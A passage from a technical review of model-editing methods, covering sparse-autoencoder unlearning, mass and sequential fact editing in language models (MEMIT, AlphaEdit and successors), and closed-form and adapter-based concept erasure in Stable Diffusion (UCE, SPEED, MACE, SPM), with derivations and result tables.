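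For the larger test on Gemma 2, Farrell and colleagues discarded features that were often active on Wikipedia text and ranked the rest by how often they were active on hazardous biology. They suppressed the top 10, 20 or 50 together, which removed several topics at once. Suppressing 10 worked best, adding less loss on web text than suppressing 20 or 50 for a similar amount of unlearning. The number of features made no clear difference to performance on the unrelated questions.

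The extra loss with 50 features may have a cause other than interference. Features further down the ranking were less active on the target text, so they may have been worse choices even when used one at a time. Farrell and colleagues don't report the separate effects of all 50, so readers can't compute an interaction term.

They compared their results with representation misdirection, which fine-tunes the weights in three layers to disrupt activations on hazardous text while preserving those on Wikipedia text. Both methods could remove a similar amount of knowledge. Suppressing features hurt performance more on the unrelated questions but increased loss less on web text. In the older Gemma model, representation misdirection also raised the share of questions answered "A" from 25% to 62%.

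In a control experiment, Farrell and colleagues kept the original features as triggers but pushed the activations along random directions. In Gemma 2, this unlearned much less and did more damage than using the features' own directions. In the older model, it worked about as well, which raises doubts about what the features contribute. They may have served mainly to detect biology, after which any large disturbance was enough to spoil the answer. In both models the knowledge remains in the weights, so the method is useful only where users can't remove the intervention.

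Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to change a lot, and later work has pursued both. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is more optimistic about the intervention, judging by its title. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive autoencoders for selective unlearning, and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) examines the number of features, which Farrell and colleagues had listed as an open problem.

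### Writing 10,000 facts in one computation

Fact editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, such as which sport Michael Jordan plays. Much of this work treats one weight matrix W in a feed-forward block (the part of each layer that processes every token separately) as a memory. The subject's name produces a key k, and the output Wk is the value v, which carries information about the subject.

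MEMIT, the method that Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, first searches for a value that would make the model give each new answer. It then looks for a weight change Δ that maps all the new keys to their new values while disturbing old associations as little as possible. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the new values as the columns of V₁, the least-squares solution is

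Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The first factor is the error that the edit must correct. C₀ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, which stand in for everything the model already knows. For a single new key k, the edit makes a fraction q/(1 + q) of the desired change, where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. If the key points in a direction that ordinary text seldom uses, q might be 9, and the edit makes 90% of the change. In a direction that ordinary text uses often, q might be 0.25, and the edit makes only 20%. MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers, six in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

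Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 false facts from a collection called CounterFact. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. They repeated the test with paraphrased questions, and also checked whether the true answer still won for similar subjects that they hadn't edited:

| GPT-J | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
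|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT, all facts together | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

The three scores for ROME, an older method that alters a single layer, are what a broken model gets by preferring one of two answers at random. ROME had worked well for up to 10 facts and began to degrade at 32. MEMIT's edits held, and a measure of repetitiveness in the generated text barely changed, but the number of similar subjects that the model got right fell by about an eighth.

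The experiment also included something close to a test for interactions. Meng and colleagues edited mixtures of two types of fact, up to 700 facts in total, and compared the results with editing each type alone. The mixtures scored close to the average of the two types, so combining them neither helped nor hurt.

### Collapse when edits arrive one after another

In practice, corrections arrive over time, and editing an already edited model is harder because a new edit can overwrite part of an earlier one. For example, suppose two keys of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the edits should change their values by r₁ and r₂. If the engineer solves for both at once and ignores the model's other knowledge, both values change exactly as intended. If the engineer instead makes the smallest weight change that fits the first fact, and then the smallest that fits the second, the first key's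 value changes by 0.64r₁ + 0.6r₂ instead of r₁.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-J one fact at a time. At first, the model slowly forgot earlier edits, and new edits increasingly damaged its facts about similar subjects. Then it abruptly forgot nearly all earlier edits, could no longer be edited and failed at ordinary language tasks. This happened between 100 and 1,000 edits with ROME and after about 1,400 with MEMIT.

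ROME and MEMIT break down for different reasons. When Gupta and colleagues applied the ROME edit that had broken the model to a fresh model, that edit alone was enough to disable it. ROME's collapse therefore comes mostly from individual bad edits rather than interference. The fact that triggered MEMIT's collapse did no such harm when edited on its own, so the damage came from the accumulation of edits, which testing single edits would not have revealed.

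AlphaEdit tries to prevent the accumulation by restricting where edits can act. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and computed the projection P onto its null space, so that PK₀ = 0. Replacing the weight change Δ with ΔP then leaves every protected output as it was:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The method also penalises changes to the model's outputs for previously edited facts. Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. The new answer became more probable than the old one for 98.9% of them, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The model kept its general abilities up to 3,000 edits, while models edited with older methods had lost most of theirs by 2,000. In GPT-J, MEMIT also reached 98.6%, so the improvement there was mainly on facts about similar subjects, with 75.5% correct compared with 63.6%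 for MEMIT.

Editing in batches means there are fewer weight changes than there are facts in these counts. For example, 2,000 facts in batches of 100 take only 20 weight changes. AlphaEdit's protection is also incomplete, since accuracy on similar subjects in Llama 3 still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", confirmed the main scores at 2,000 facts and then went on to 10,000. This is the share of edited facts for which the new answer won:

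| Model | 2,000 facts | 5,000 facts | 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

In the middle column, GPT-J loses its edits by 5,000 facts but has nearly all of them at 10,000. It is hard to see how this could happen, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. Their tests of general ability are easier to interpret. In Llama 3 8B, the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 facts, and the score on a reading test fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also got worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones after about 5,000 facts.

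AlphaEdit barely worked in two other models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that in Gemma 2, a normalisation step after the feed-forward layer rescales the edit. They also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text even when the probability scores matched those in the original paper, and they couldn't determine whether the editing or the released code caused this.

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains why AlphaEdit's protection of existing knowledge, which is exact in theory, weakens over many edits. The protected keys usually occupy every dimension to some degree, so their true null space contains no nonzero directions. AlphaEdit treats directions that the keys use only slightly as unused, so each edit changes the protected outputs a little. Over 2,000 edits in Llama 3 8B, these changes grew and often exceeded MEMIT's. BetaEdit puts the penalty for disturbing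 old knowledge back into the formula and periodically adds past edits to the protected space. The paper reports that the method still works after 10,000 edits.

Solving for all the facts jointly avoids most of the problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that joint editing still worked in Llama 3 8B at 10,000 facts, whereas sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000. They then derived a sequential update that gives exactly the same weights as the joint solution. Their formula simplifies to

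W ← W + λ(v − Wk) kᵀA⁻¹,

where λ is the weight given to new facts, and A is a running sum over the ordinary keys and all edited keys so far, including the new one. The engineer has to store A but not the old facts. In exact arithmetic the order of the edits then makes no difference, though rounding errors can build up over a long sequence.

The same paper gives upper bounds on how large the edited weights can become. The bound grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, and logarithmically if each edit protects the earlier keys. It stays constant for the joint solution. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) derives exponential growth for the most basic update and also observes it in measurements. The results are compatible because the first paper's bounds assume that the correction in each edit stays below a fixed size. If the corrections grow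 along with the weights, the weights can grow exponentially.

Unrelated abilities fail partly for reasons other than large weights. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the failure to gradual corruption of the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. These directions are also the ones most closely tied to general ability. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found that in models for both images and text, later edits kept changing the same small set of coordinates, mostly in the same direction, so the changes add up.

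*UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance up to 2 million edits, the highest count so far. However, a language model graded the answers on only one dataset, and not after 2 million edits. Such grading matters because Suresh and Hariharan found incoherent text despite good probability scores.

### Why 10,000 facts are not 10,000 behaviours

A fact edit succeeds when the model assigns a higher probability to one specified answer than to another on questions about one subject. Suppressing a behaviour such as flattery is different because flattery has no single subject or replacement, and the method has to work on prompts of every kind.

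The number of edited facts isn't comparable to the number of steering vectors either. A question about Michael Jordan produces a key that overlaps strongly with only a few of the 10,000 edited keys, so most of the edits should have little effect on the answer. But every ungated steering vector acts on every token. Fact editing is closer to steering with very selective gates, so its success with thousands of edits is no evidence that a model would still work with even a few dozen ungated vectors.

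The evidence on sequential removal has the same limit. Removal requests arrive over time, but every language-model method listed in the review in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) edits facts. Wu, Lu and colleagues point out that these edits have no common target, since each fact gets its own new answer. An image eraser, by contrast, may map 100 celebrities to the single anchor "person", which gives its edits another way to interfere.

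Some lessons should still carry over to behaviours. Solving for all changes together, rather than adding up separate solutions, lets the engineer correct for overlap. The method protects only what the engineer lists, and small unintended changes to those items can still add up. Collapse can be sudden, so good results at 1,000 interventions don't guarantee that the next 500 are safe. The least-squares formula transfers most directly, and image researchers apply a closely related formula to the cross-attention weights.

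## Erasing many image concepts in a single edit

Gandikota and colleagues used Unified Concept Editing (UCE) to remove 100 artistic styles from Stable Diffusion. UCE's formula is close to MEMIT's formula for editing facts, but UCE edits the cross-attention matrices instead of feed-forward ones. It also lets the engineer list the concepts to protect.

### Deriving the formula

Let W₀ be one of the original matrices (W_k or W_v in some layer), cᵢ the text vector of a concept in the erase set E, and aᵢ the text vector of its anchor. The target output for cᵢ is vᵢ = W₀aᵢ, and each concept cⱼ in the retain set R should keep its old output, W₀cⱼ. UCE picks the new matrix W with the smallest total squared error:

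Σ_E |Wcᵢ − vᵢ|² + Σ_R |Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ|².

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

Σ_E (Wcᵢ − vᵢ)cᵢᵀ + Σ_R (Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ)cⱼᵀ = 0.

Moving the terms without W to the other side and multiplying by an inverse gives the solution:

W = (Σ_E vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_R W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_R cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹.

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole text space, which requires at least 768 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add an artificial retained vector along each coordinate axis. These vectors add λI, a multiple of the identity matrix, to the second bracket and λW₀ to the first. If the retain set contains only these vectors, the formula reduces to TIME, an older method that penalizes change equally in every direction.

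The edit takes less than a minute. If a concept's name has several tokens, UCE edits the vector of the last one. The same formula can do more than erase. To tone down nudity, UCE uses the empty prompt as the anchor. To even out the gender of the people drawn for a profession, it uses the profession's own vector plus a measured amount of "male" or "female" as the target. Changing one profession disturbs others, so Gandikota and colleagues adjust them in rounds and move each finished profession into the retain set.

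Their combined edit of styles, professions and nudity worked about as well as separate edits. The average deviation from an equal gender ratio was 0.67 in the original model, 0.22 when they edited only the professions, and 0.27 in the combined edit. Nude images fell by 49% when they erased only nudity and by 58% in the combined edit. The extra reduction may be a side effect of erasing the artists' styles, but the size of any interaction between the edits is unknown without a count for a model with only those styles erased.

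### How one erasure reaches other concepts

Every token of every prompt passes through the same W_k and W_v in a given layer, so an engineer can't store each erasure in its own place. Subtracting W₀ from the solution gives the change in output for any text vector x:

(W − W₀)x = Σ_E (vᵢ − W₀cᵢ)(cᵢᵀN⁻¹x),

where N is the second bracket of the solution, including λI. The term vᵢ − W₀cᵢ is the correction that turns concept i into its anchor, and the number cᵢᵀN⁻¹x is the share of that correction that x receives. Ideally the share is 1 for concept i itself and 0 for everything else.

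After 100 erasures, an unrelated word receives a share of each of the 100 corrections. When the targets are all celebrities and the anchor is always "person", the corrections have a common component pointing from the average celebrity towards "person", which adds up across shares with the same sign. Corrections in random directions would partly cancel.

The size of λ also matters. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, show that erasing a single concept c moves a retained concept p by |cᵀN⁻¹p| / |cᵀN⁻¹c| times as much as it moves c. Suppose c and p both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. The formula then gives these shares of the correction:

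| λ | Share for the erased concept | Share for the retained concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 1% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

So a λ that is large relative to the squared length of the text vectors weakens the erasure and disturbs the retained concept. The right setting may therefore differ between models.

### How many concepts fit in one matrix

The last row of the table also holds for longer lists. Vectors are linearly independent if none is a linear combination of the others, and a linear map can send such vectors to any chosen outputs. So if the erased and retained vectors together are linearly independent, some W erases every vector in the first group and preserves every vector in the second exactly, even if the vectors overlap. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, at most 768 vectors can be linearly independent.

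With more vectors than that, the requirements start to conflict. For example, if a target's vector is the average of two retained vectors, its output must be the average of their outputs, which is what it was before the edit. No matrix can erase the target without disturbing at least one of the retained concepts. Retained vectors can depend on one another without causing trouble, because fixing the outputs of two vectors also fixes the output of any mixture of them. Unless the anchors happen to agree, the condition for an exact edit is therefore

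number of erased concepts + rank of the retain set ≤ 768,

where the rank is the number of independent vectors in the set. With 100 retained people, there is room for at least 668 erasures if their vectors are independent. With 900 retained artists, there may be no room at all.

Past this limit, the edit degrades gradually because least squares spreads the error over the whole list. Each listed concept c has a share cᵀN⁻¹c in its own correction, and these shares add up to at most 768, so with 1,000 concepts the average share is at most 77%.

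An edit that stays below the limit can still do harm. If a target and a retained concept have a cosine of 0.99, only a component of length 0.14 distinguishes the target. The edit has to produce the full correction from that component, so it magnifies small differences in that direction about sevenfold. A prompt that slightly shifts the retained concept's vector in that direction could change the concept's output a lot.

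Prompts do shift these vectors. Zhang and colleagues built a method that leaves the output for every retained vector exactly unchanged. When they used it to erase ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, accuracy on the other nine still fell by 2.4 points on average. They attribute this to the text encoder, which adds information about a word's position and mixes in information from other words, so a word in a prompt has a different vector from the retained one. In FLUX, a newer image model, they instead edited the embedding layer, before any mixing, and the average drop was 0.6 points.

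Even an exact edit protects only the retained vectors and their linear combinations. The vectors for 100 retained people span at most 100 of the 768 dimensions. If a word's vector lies partly outside that span, its output can change, by an amount that depends on how much the vector overlaps with the part of the target vectors that the edit uses.

### A thousand artists

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE's limits on a list of 1,000 artists. They erased n of them, retained the other 1,000 − n, and had the edited model draw everyday scenes from COCO captions:

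| Artists erased | Artists retained | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.37 |
| 5 | 995 | 31.25 | 0.08 | 14.30 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

With up to 100 erasures, the pictures still matched their captions fairly well. By 500, both the match and the image quality had collapsed. The table has no rows between 100 and 500, so the collapse could have begun anywhere in that range. Sample pictures for artists on neither list began to change after about 300 erasures.

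In the table, the retain set shrinks as the erase set grows, so a reader can't tell how much of the damage comes from erasing 500 artists and how much from retaining only 500. The last row has no retained artists, so it tests TIME's formula and not the full method.

Another of their experiments suggests that interference depends heavily on the size of the retain set. They erased 10 artists, varied the number they retained, and measured interference on 100 artists in neither set. It was close to zero only when they retained at least 500 artists. Since erasing 10 artists required a retain set of that size, erasing 500 may well require a larger one.

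Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a "critical mass" of artists to keep its general abilities. A simpler explanation is that the edit changed the output for ordinary words. COCO captions rarely depend on any painter's style, so losing the artists alone shouldn't stop the model from drawing the objects in those captions, such as a bus.

The counting limit doesn't explain where the collapse occurs. The two lists in every row total 1,000 concepts, more than the 768 that could be independent, yet the first five edits did little damage. The rows differ in how many corrections leak and how strong the protection against them is.

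### A hundred celebrities

A later test of UCE gave much worse results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, erased 10, 50 and 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and retained the same 100 other celebrities each time, so only the erase set varied. They used a face-recognition program to score the portraits and also generated images from 1,000 COCO captions:

| Celebrities erased with UCE | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised | CLIP score on COCO |
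|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90–93% | 89.7% | 26.53 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 71.2% | 24.07 |
| 50 | 0.0% | 31.9% | 13.45 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 20.9% | 13.49 |

The damage grows with the number of erasures even when the retain set stays the same. The first 10 erasures reduced the recognition rate for retained people to 79% of its original value. If every further 10 had reduced it by the same proportion, the rate would have been 28% after 50 erasures and 9% after 100. The measured rates were 32% and 21%, so the losses roughly compound at first and then slow down.

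Here, 100 erasures lowered the CLIP score by 49%, compared with only 4% in the artist table. Only the relative changes are comparable because the scores are on different scales: the unedited model scores 31.32 in one paper and 26.53 in the other. Testing faces in one study and everyday scenes in the other doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the everyday scenes also collapsed in Li and colleagues' test.

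The size of the retain set is a more likely cause. At 100 erasures, Gandikota and colleagues retained 900 artists, while Li and colleagues retained 100 people. Each retained vector adds to N, so similar vectors receive a smaller share of the corrections. The 900 artists may cover most directions in the text space and so incidentally protect many ordinary words. The 100 people leave at least 668 dimensions protected only by λI.

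But the retain set can't be the whole explanation. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object at once without retaining any concepts, the CLIP score fell by only 1%, to 31.02. Erasing ten celebrities lowered it by 9%, even with 100 people in the retain set. Celebrities may be harder to erase safely because their anchor, "person", is closely related to what many everyday captions describe.

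Differences in settings are another possibility. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Many, Forget Right*, ran the published UCE code and found more damage than the original paper had reported:

| Concepts erased with UCE | CLIP score, original paper | CLIP score, Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 31.43 |
| 10 objects | 31.02 | 29.45 |
| 50 artists | 31.22 | 28.21 |

For the 50 artists, FID was 43.7 in the new test and 15.1 in the original. A smaller retain set could explain the difference for artists but not for objects, because the original test retained none. The remaining possible causes for objects are the choice of anchors, the model version, the weight λ or some other detail of the code.

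The artist table is therefore probably close to a best case for UCE. A fair comparison would use the same code and settings to erase 100 artists with 100 retained, and 100 celebrities with 900 retained. Neither paper includes this test.

Erasure does the most damage to concepts similar to the targets. Deng and colleagues assembled five groups of objects that look alike, erased two objects from each group and tested the other three. With UCE, accuracy on these untargeted objects fell from 86.6% to 5.6%. Accuracy on German shepherds, for instance, fell from 78% to 3% when the targets included the golden retriever and the Labrador. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues more broadly that erasure methods treat concepts as separate things that can be suppressed independently, which fails when concepts overlap. UCE's formula corrects for overlap between the text vectors on its lists, but it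 can't correct for overlap with unlisted concepts.

Deng and colleagues' own method, ScaPre, also computes its edit in closed form, without training, but does less damage. It penalises changes along directions that many targets share, concentrates the edit on outputs that respond to the targets, and then pulls the matrix back towards the original. In the test with similar objects, accuracy after ScaPre's edit was 5.8% on the targets and 76.3% on their neighbours. After erasing 50 varied objects, ScaPre had a CLIP score of 29.41, compared with 22.23 for UCE. UCE erased the targets more completely, with 0% accuracy compared with 3.9% for ScaPre.

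### Does UCE always disturb what it retains?

Li and colleagues developed SPEED partly because they concluded, from a proof in their appendix, that UCE's total error on the retain set is always above some positive number. This seems to contradict the counting argument that an exact edit exists whenever all the vectors are independent.

Different assumptions about λ explain most of the conflict. The proof assumes that λ is nonzero, as it is in practice, while the exact edit requires λ to approach zero. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.6, the retained concept's share of the correction is positive for every positive λ and shrinks towards zero as λ does.

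The proof also needs an unstated assumption. If there is one retained concept and it is orthogonal to a single target, its share of the error is zero whatever λ is, even though this case meets all the conditions in the appendix. With one retained concept and one target, the error therefore results from overlap combined with λ and is not inherent to least squares. The proof also doesn't show that the error grows with the number of erasures. The bound is divided by the squared size of N, which grows as the list gets longer, so the guaranteed minimum may even shrink. The evidence that damage accumulates comes from the experiments.

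### Restricting the edit to the null space

SPEED, which Li and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, makes the retain set a strict constraint instead of one side of a compromise. Like AlphaEdit, it allows only changes of the form ΔP, where P projects onto the null space of the protected vectors, here the columns of a matrix C₀. With the targets as the columns of C₁ and their anchors as the columns of A, SPEED minimises

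|(W₀ + ΔP)C₁ − W₀A|² + |ΔP|².

The second term keeps the edit small. The number of dimensions in which the edit can act is

dimension of the null space = d − rank(C₀),

with d = 768 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each independent concept in the retain set uses up one of them. Li and colleagues' retain set for artistic styles has 1,734 entries, enough to fill the whole space and leave no exact null space.

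To make more room for the edit, SPEED can use the same approximation as AlphaEdit and treat directions with singular values below a cut-off as free to edit, so the retained concepts change a little. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their own similar method, this change is at most the size of the edit times the largest ignored singular value. A higher cut-off therefore gives the edit more room but protects the retained concepts less.

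SPEED's main remedy is to shorten the retain set. It first computes a trial edit that ignores the retain set and measures how far this edit would move each retained concept. It then keeps only the concepts that would move more than average, because the others would take up dimensions without needing much protection.

The method then adds slightly altered copies of the remaining concepts, to protect nearby text vectors as well. It makes each copy by moving the concept's text vector in a direction that barely changes the output of W₀, so the copy should still mean nearly the same thing. Finally, it requires the edit to preserve the outputs for the empty prompt and for the marker that starts every prompt, because every image depends on them.

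Li and colleagues added these parts one by one while erasing Van Gogh. They measured the CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts, where lower means more thorough erasure, and the average FID between the edited and original models' images for four other artists:

| Method | CLIP score, Van Gogh | FID, other artists |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 28.75 | – |
| UCE | 28.10 | 44.5 |
| Null space of the full retain set | 27.20 | 50.4 |
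| With fixed opening marker and empty prompt | 27.20 | 48.2 |
| With filtering | 26.68 | 38.0 |
| With altered copies (full SPEED) | 26.29 | 29.4 |

With the full retain set, the null-space method erased Van Gogh more thoroughly than UCE did but also disturbed other artists' styles more. Filtering the retain set improved both erasure and preservation, which fits the idea that the full set had left too little room for the edit. When Li and colleagues raised the filtering threshold well above the average, erasure improved further, but the other artists' styles changed more because too few concepts remained in the set to represent them.

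Part of SPEED's advantage over UCE comes from editing only the value matrices, not from the null space. UCE also edits the keys. When Li and colleagues had SPEED edit both, the average FID for the other artists rose from 29.4 to 42.0, nearly as high as UCE's 44.5. Even then, SPEED erased Van Gogh much more thoroughly than UCE did, so the null space may help with erasure. The paper doesn't include a version of UCE that edits only the values, which would be a fairer baseline.

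### SPEED with 100 celebrities

On the same celebrities that UCE had handled badly, SPEED did far better:

| Celebrities erased with SPEED | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 89.1% | 26.47 | 30.0 |
| 50 | 3.5% | 88.5% | 26.46 | 39.2 |
| 100 | 5.9% | 85.5% | 26.22 | 45.0 |

Removing 100 celebrities took 5 seconds and lowered recognition of the retained celebrities by about 4 points. MACE, which trains an adapter for each celebrity, scored 80.2% in the same test and took about half an hour.

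Erasure became slightly weaker as the list grew, and images of unrelated everyday scenes changed more. Their FID rose from 30 to 45, while their CLIP score stayed almost the same. This FID isn't comparable with the values near 15 in the artist table, because it measures distance from the unedited model's images and uses only 1,000 captions.

The 100 retained celebrities in the results are the same 100 that SPEED received as its retain set before the edit, so the test is weaker evidence of how well it preserves people on neither list. Gandikota and colleagues also test artists on neither list, and doing the same here would be a stricter check.

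This test also leaves a large null space. A hundred retained people take up at most 100 of the 768 dimensions, so at least 668 remain for the 100 erasures. Filtering matters most when the retain set is large, but the paper uses its large retain sets, of over 1,000 artists or fictional characters, with at most three erasures. Li and colleagues did not combine a large erase set with a large retain set, as a public image service would probably need to do.

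More dimensions alone may not solve the problem. In *Empty SPACE*, Novello and Tonello (2026) report that closed-form methods erase concepts less effectively in Stable Diffusion XL than in the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though XL's text vectors have 2,048 numbers and, by the counting argument, should have room for far more concepts. They address this by setting 80 to 90% of the edited cross-attention weights to zero while erasing the concepts, which confines each erasure to fewer dimensions.

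## Training one eraser per concept and merging them

An engineer can train a small adapter for each concept and combine the adapters afterwards, instead of computing one weight change for the whole list. The usual adapter is a LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices, BD, to a weight matrix W. In the smallest version, B is a single column and D is a single row. For a 1,280 by 768 weight matrix, this means training 2,048 numbers instead of almost a million.

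For a text vector c, the adapter adds B(Dc) to the output. The number Dc measures how well c matches the concept, and B is the correction. If an engineer simply adds up 100 adapters, the first target's vector c₁ receives

B₁(D₁c₁) + B₂(D₂c₁) + … + B₁₀₀(D₁₀₀c₁).

The engineer wants only the first term. The other 99 are interference, and a retained concept receives 100 terms when it should receive none.

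### How MACE erases and merges

MACE (Lu et al.) works in three steps. First, a closed-form edit removes traces of the target from neighbouring words. For example, if a prompt mentions an airplane, the edit gives the surrounding words the keys and values they would have if the prompt said "sky" instead. It does not change the keys and values of "airplane" itself.

The second step trains an adapter for each target. The original model draws eight pictures of the target, and a segmentation program marks the region M that shows it. Over 50 training steps, the adapter learns to reduce the attention A that this region pays to the target's name, by minimising

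Σ |A ⊙ M|²,

where ⊙ multiplies the two maps point by point.

The third step merges the adapters. For each target i, it takes the text vectors e from prompts that name the target and computes their outputs with only adapter i switched on. It then solves for one matrix W* that reproduces all these outputs:

Σᵢ Σₑ |W*e − (W′ + BᵢDᵢ)e|² + λ Σₚ |W*p − Wp|².

Here W′ is the matrix after the first step, W is the original, and the vectors p come from everyday captions and from the people to be retained. This least-squares problem has a closed-form solution, as in UCE. Each desired output comes from a single adapter, so it contains none of the 99 unwanted terms.

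### A hundred celebrities with parts of the method removed

Lu and colleagues tested versions of MACE on their list of 100 erased and 100 retained celebrities:

| Version | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| First step only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| Adapters merged by weighted sum | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| Adapters merged by least squares | 18.7% | 61.8% |
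| Same, trained mainly on later denoising steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

The third and fourth versions differ only in how they merge the adapters. Merging by least squares nearly doubled the share of retained people the program recognised, but it left 19% of the erased people recognisable. Part of the gain may therefore come from weaker erasure rather than less interference.

Another of their experiments shows that weaker erasure alone can preserve more of the retained people. They adapted only the value matrices and varied the number of training steps. After 50 steps, the program recognised 0.8% of the erased people and 39% of the retained ones. After one step, it recognised 15% of the erased people and 82% of the retained ones. A fair test of the merging formula would compare it with a weighted sum of weaker adapters, but the ablation doesn't include that comparison.

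The weighted sum erased the 100 people almost completely, which is surprising because its weights add up to 1. If the weights are equal, each adapter acts at only 1% of its strength. The most likely explanation is that the adapters have a lot in common. Averaging shrinks whatever is unique to one adapter a hundredfold, but it keeps whatever all 100 share at full strength. If every adapter partly suppresses faces in general, the average will too, and images of the people meant to be kept will get worse.

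Training on later steps improved both figures, so this gain did not come from weaker erasure. This training changes the adapters but not how they are merged, so some of the damage in the weighted sum was probably the accumulated harm that each adapter does on its own. Lu and colleagues didn't try a weighted sum of the improved adapters, so it is unknown how much the merging formula still contributes to the damage with more precise adapters.

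### Why shared first names are hard

The erased list includes Jennifer Aniston, Jennifer Lawrence and Jennifer Lopez, and the retained list includes Jennifer Connelly. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so if a prompt for each woman begins "a portrait of Jennifer", the vector for "Jennifer" is the same in all four, and the vectors differ only from the surname onward. Three adapters learn to suppress the shared vector in different ways, while protecting Connelly requires the original output. One matrix can give a vector only one output, so the least-squares solution is a compromise.

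The method also uses timing to tell apart people whose names overlap. A portrait begins as a vague outline that could become almost anyone, so changing the early steps for Bill Clinton can also disturb Bill Murray. Lu and colleagues train mostly at noise levels 200 to 400, out of 1,000, when the picture already shows a particular person. They say the benefit is small when the targets' names don't overlap, so the gain of 23 points for retained people may not carry over to other lists.

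### A hundred artists

Lu and colleagues also erased 100 artists and tested 100 others, which helps explain the conflicting results for UCE. UCE did little harm to everyday pictures when Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists and retained 900. In Lu and colleagues' test, presumably with only 100 artists retained, its CLIP score on everyday captions fell to 19.17 and its FID rose to 77.7. The unedited models had almost identical scores in the two papers. This supports the idea that UCE needs a large retain set, and not that artists are simply easier to erase than celebrities.

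In the same test, MACE had a CLIP score of 29.51 and an FID of 12.7. Its score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 29.6 to 22.6 for the erased artists, but only from 28.9 to 28.6 for the retained ones. UCE erased slightly more thoroughly, lowering the match score to 21.3 for the erased artists, but it also lowered the score for the retained artists to 25.7.

MACE still gets worse as the list of concepts to erase grows. Lu and colleagues report that their combined score declines clearly as the number of erased celebrities rises from 10 to 100, and they expect this to limit the method when the list reaches thousands. The people they use to test retention are the same ones the method explicitly protects.

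### Adapters that respond to the prompt

SPM, published in 2024, never merges its adapters. Lyu, Yang and colleagues, in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, add an adapter of rank 1 to the linear and convolution layers of the denoising network and leave the original weights unchanged. When several are installed, a layer with input x computes

y = Wx + Σ γᵢBᵢ(Dᵢx),

where γᵢ is a gate that depends on the prompt. The gate is the larger of two numbers: the cosine similarity between the prompt and the concept's name, and the fraction of the name's tokens that occur in the prompt. For a long prompt about a night sky "in the style of Van Gogh", the cosine is only 0.46. But both parts of the name occur in the prompt, so the gate opens fully.

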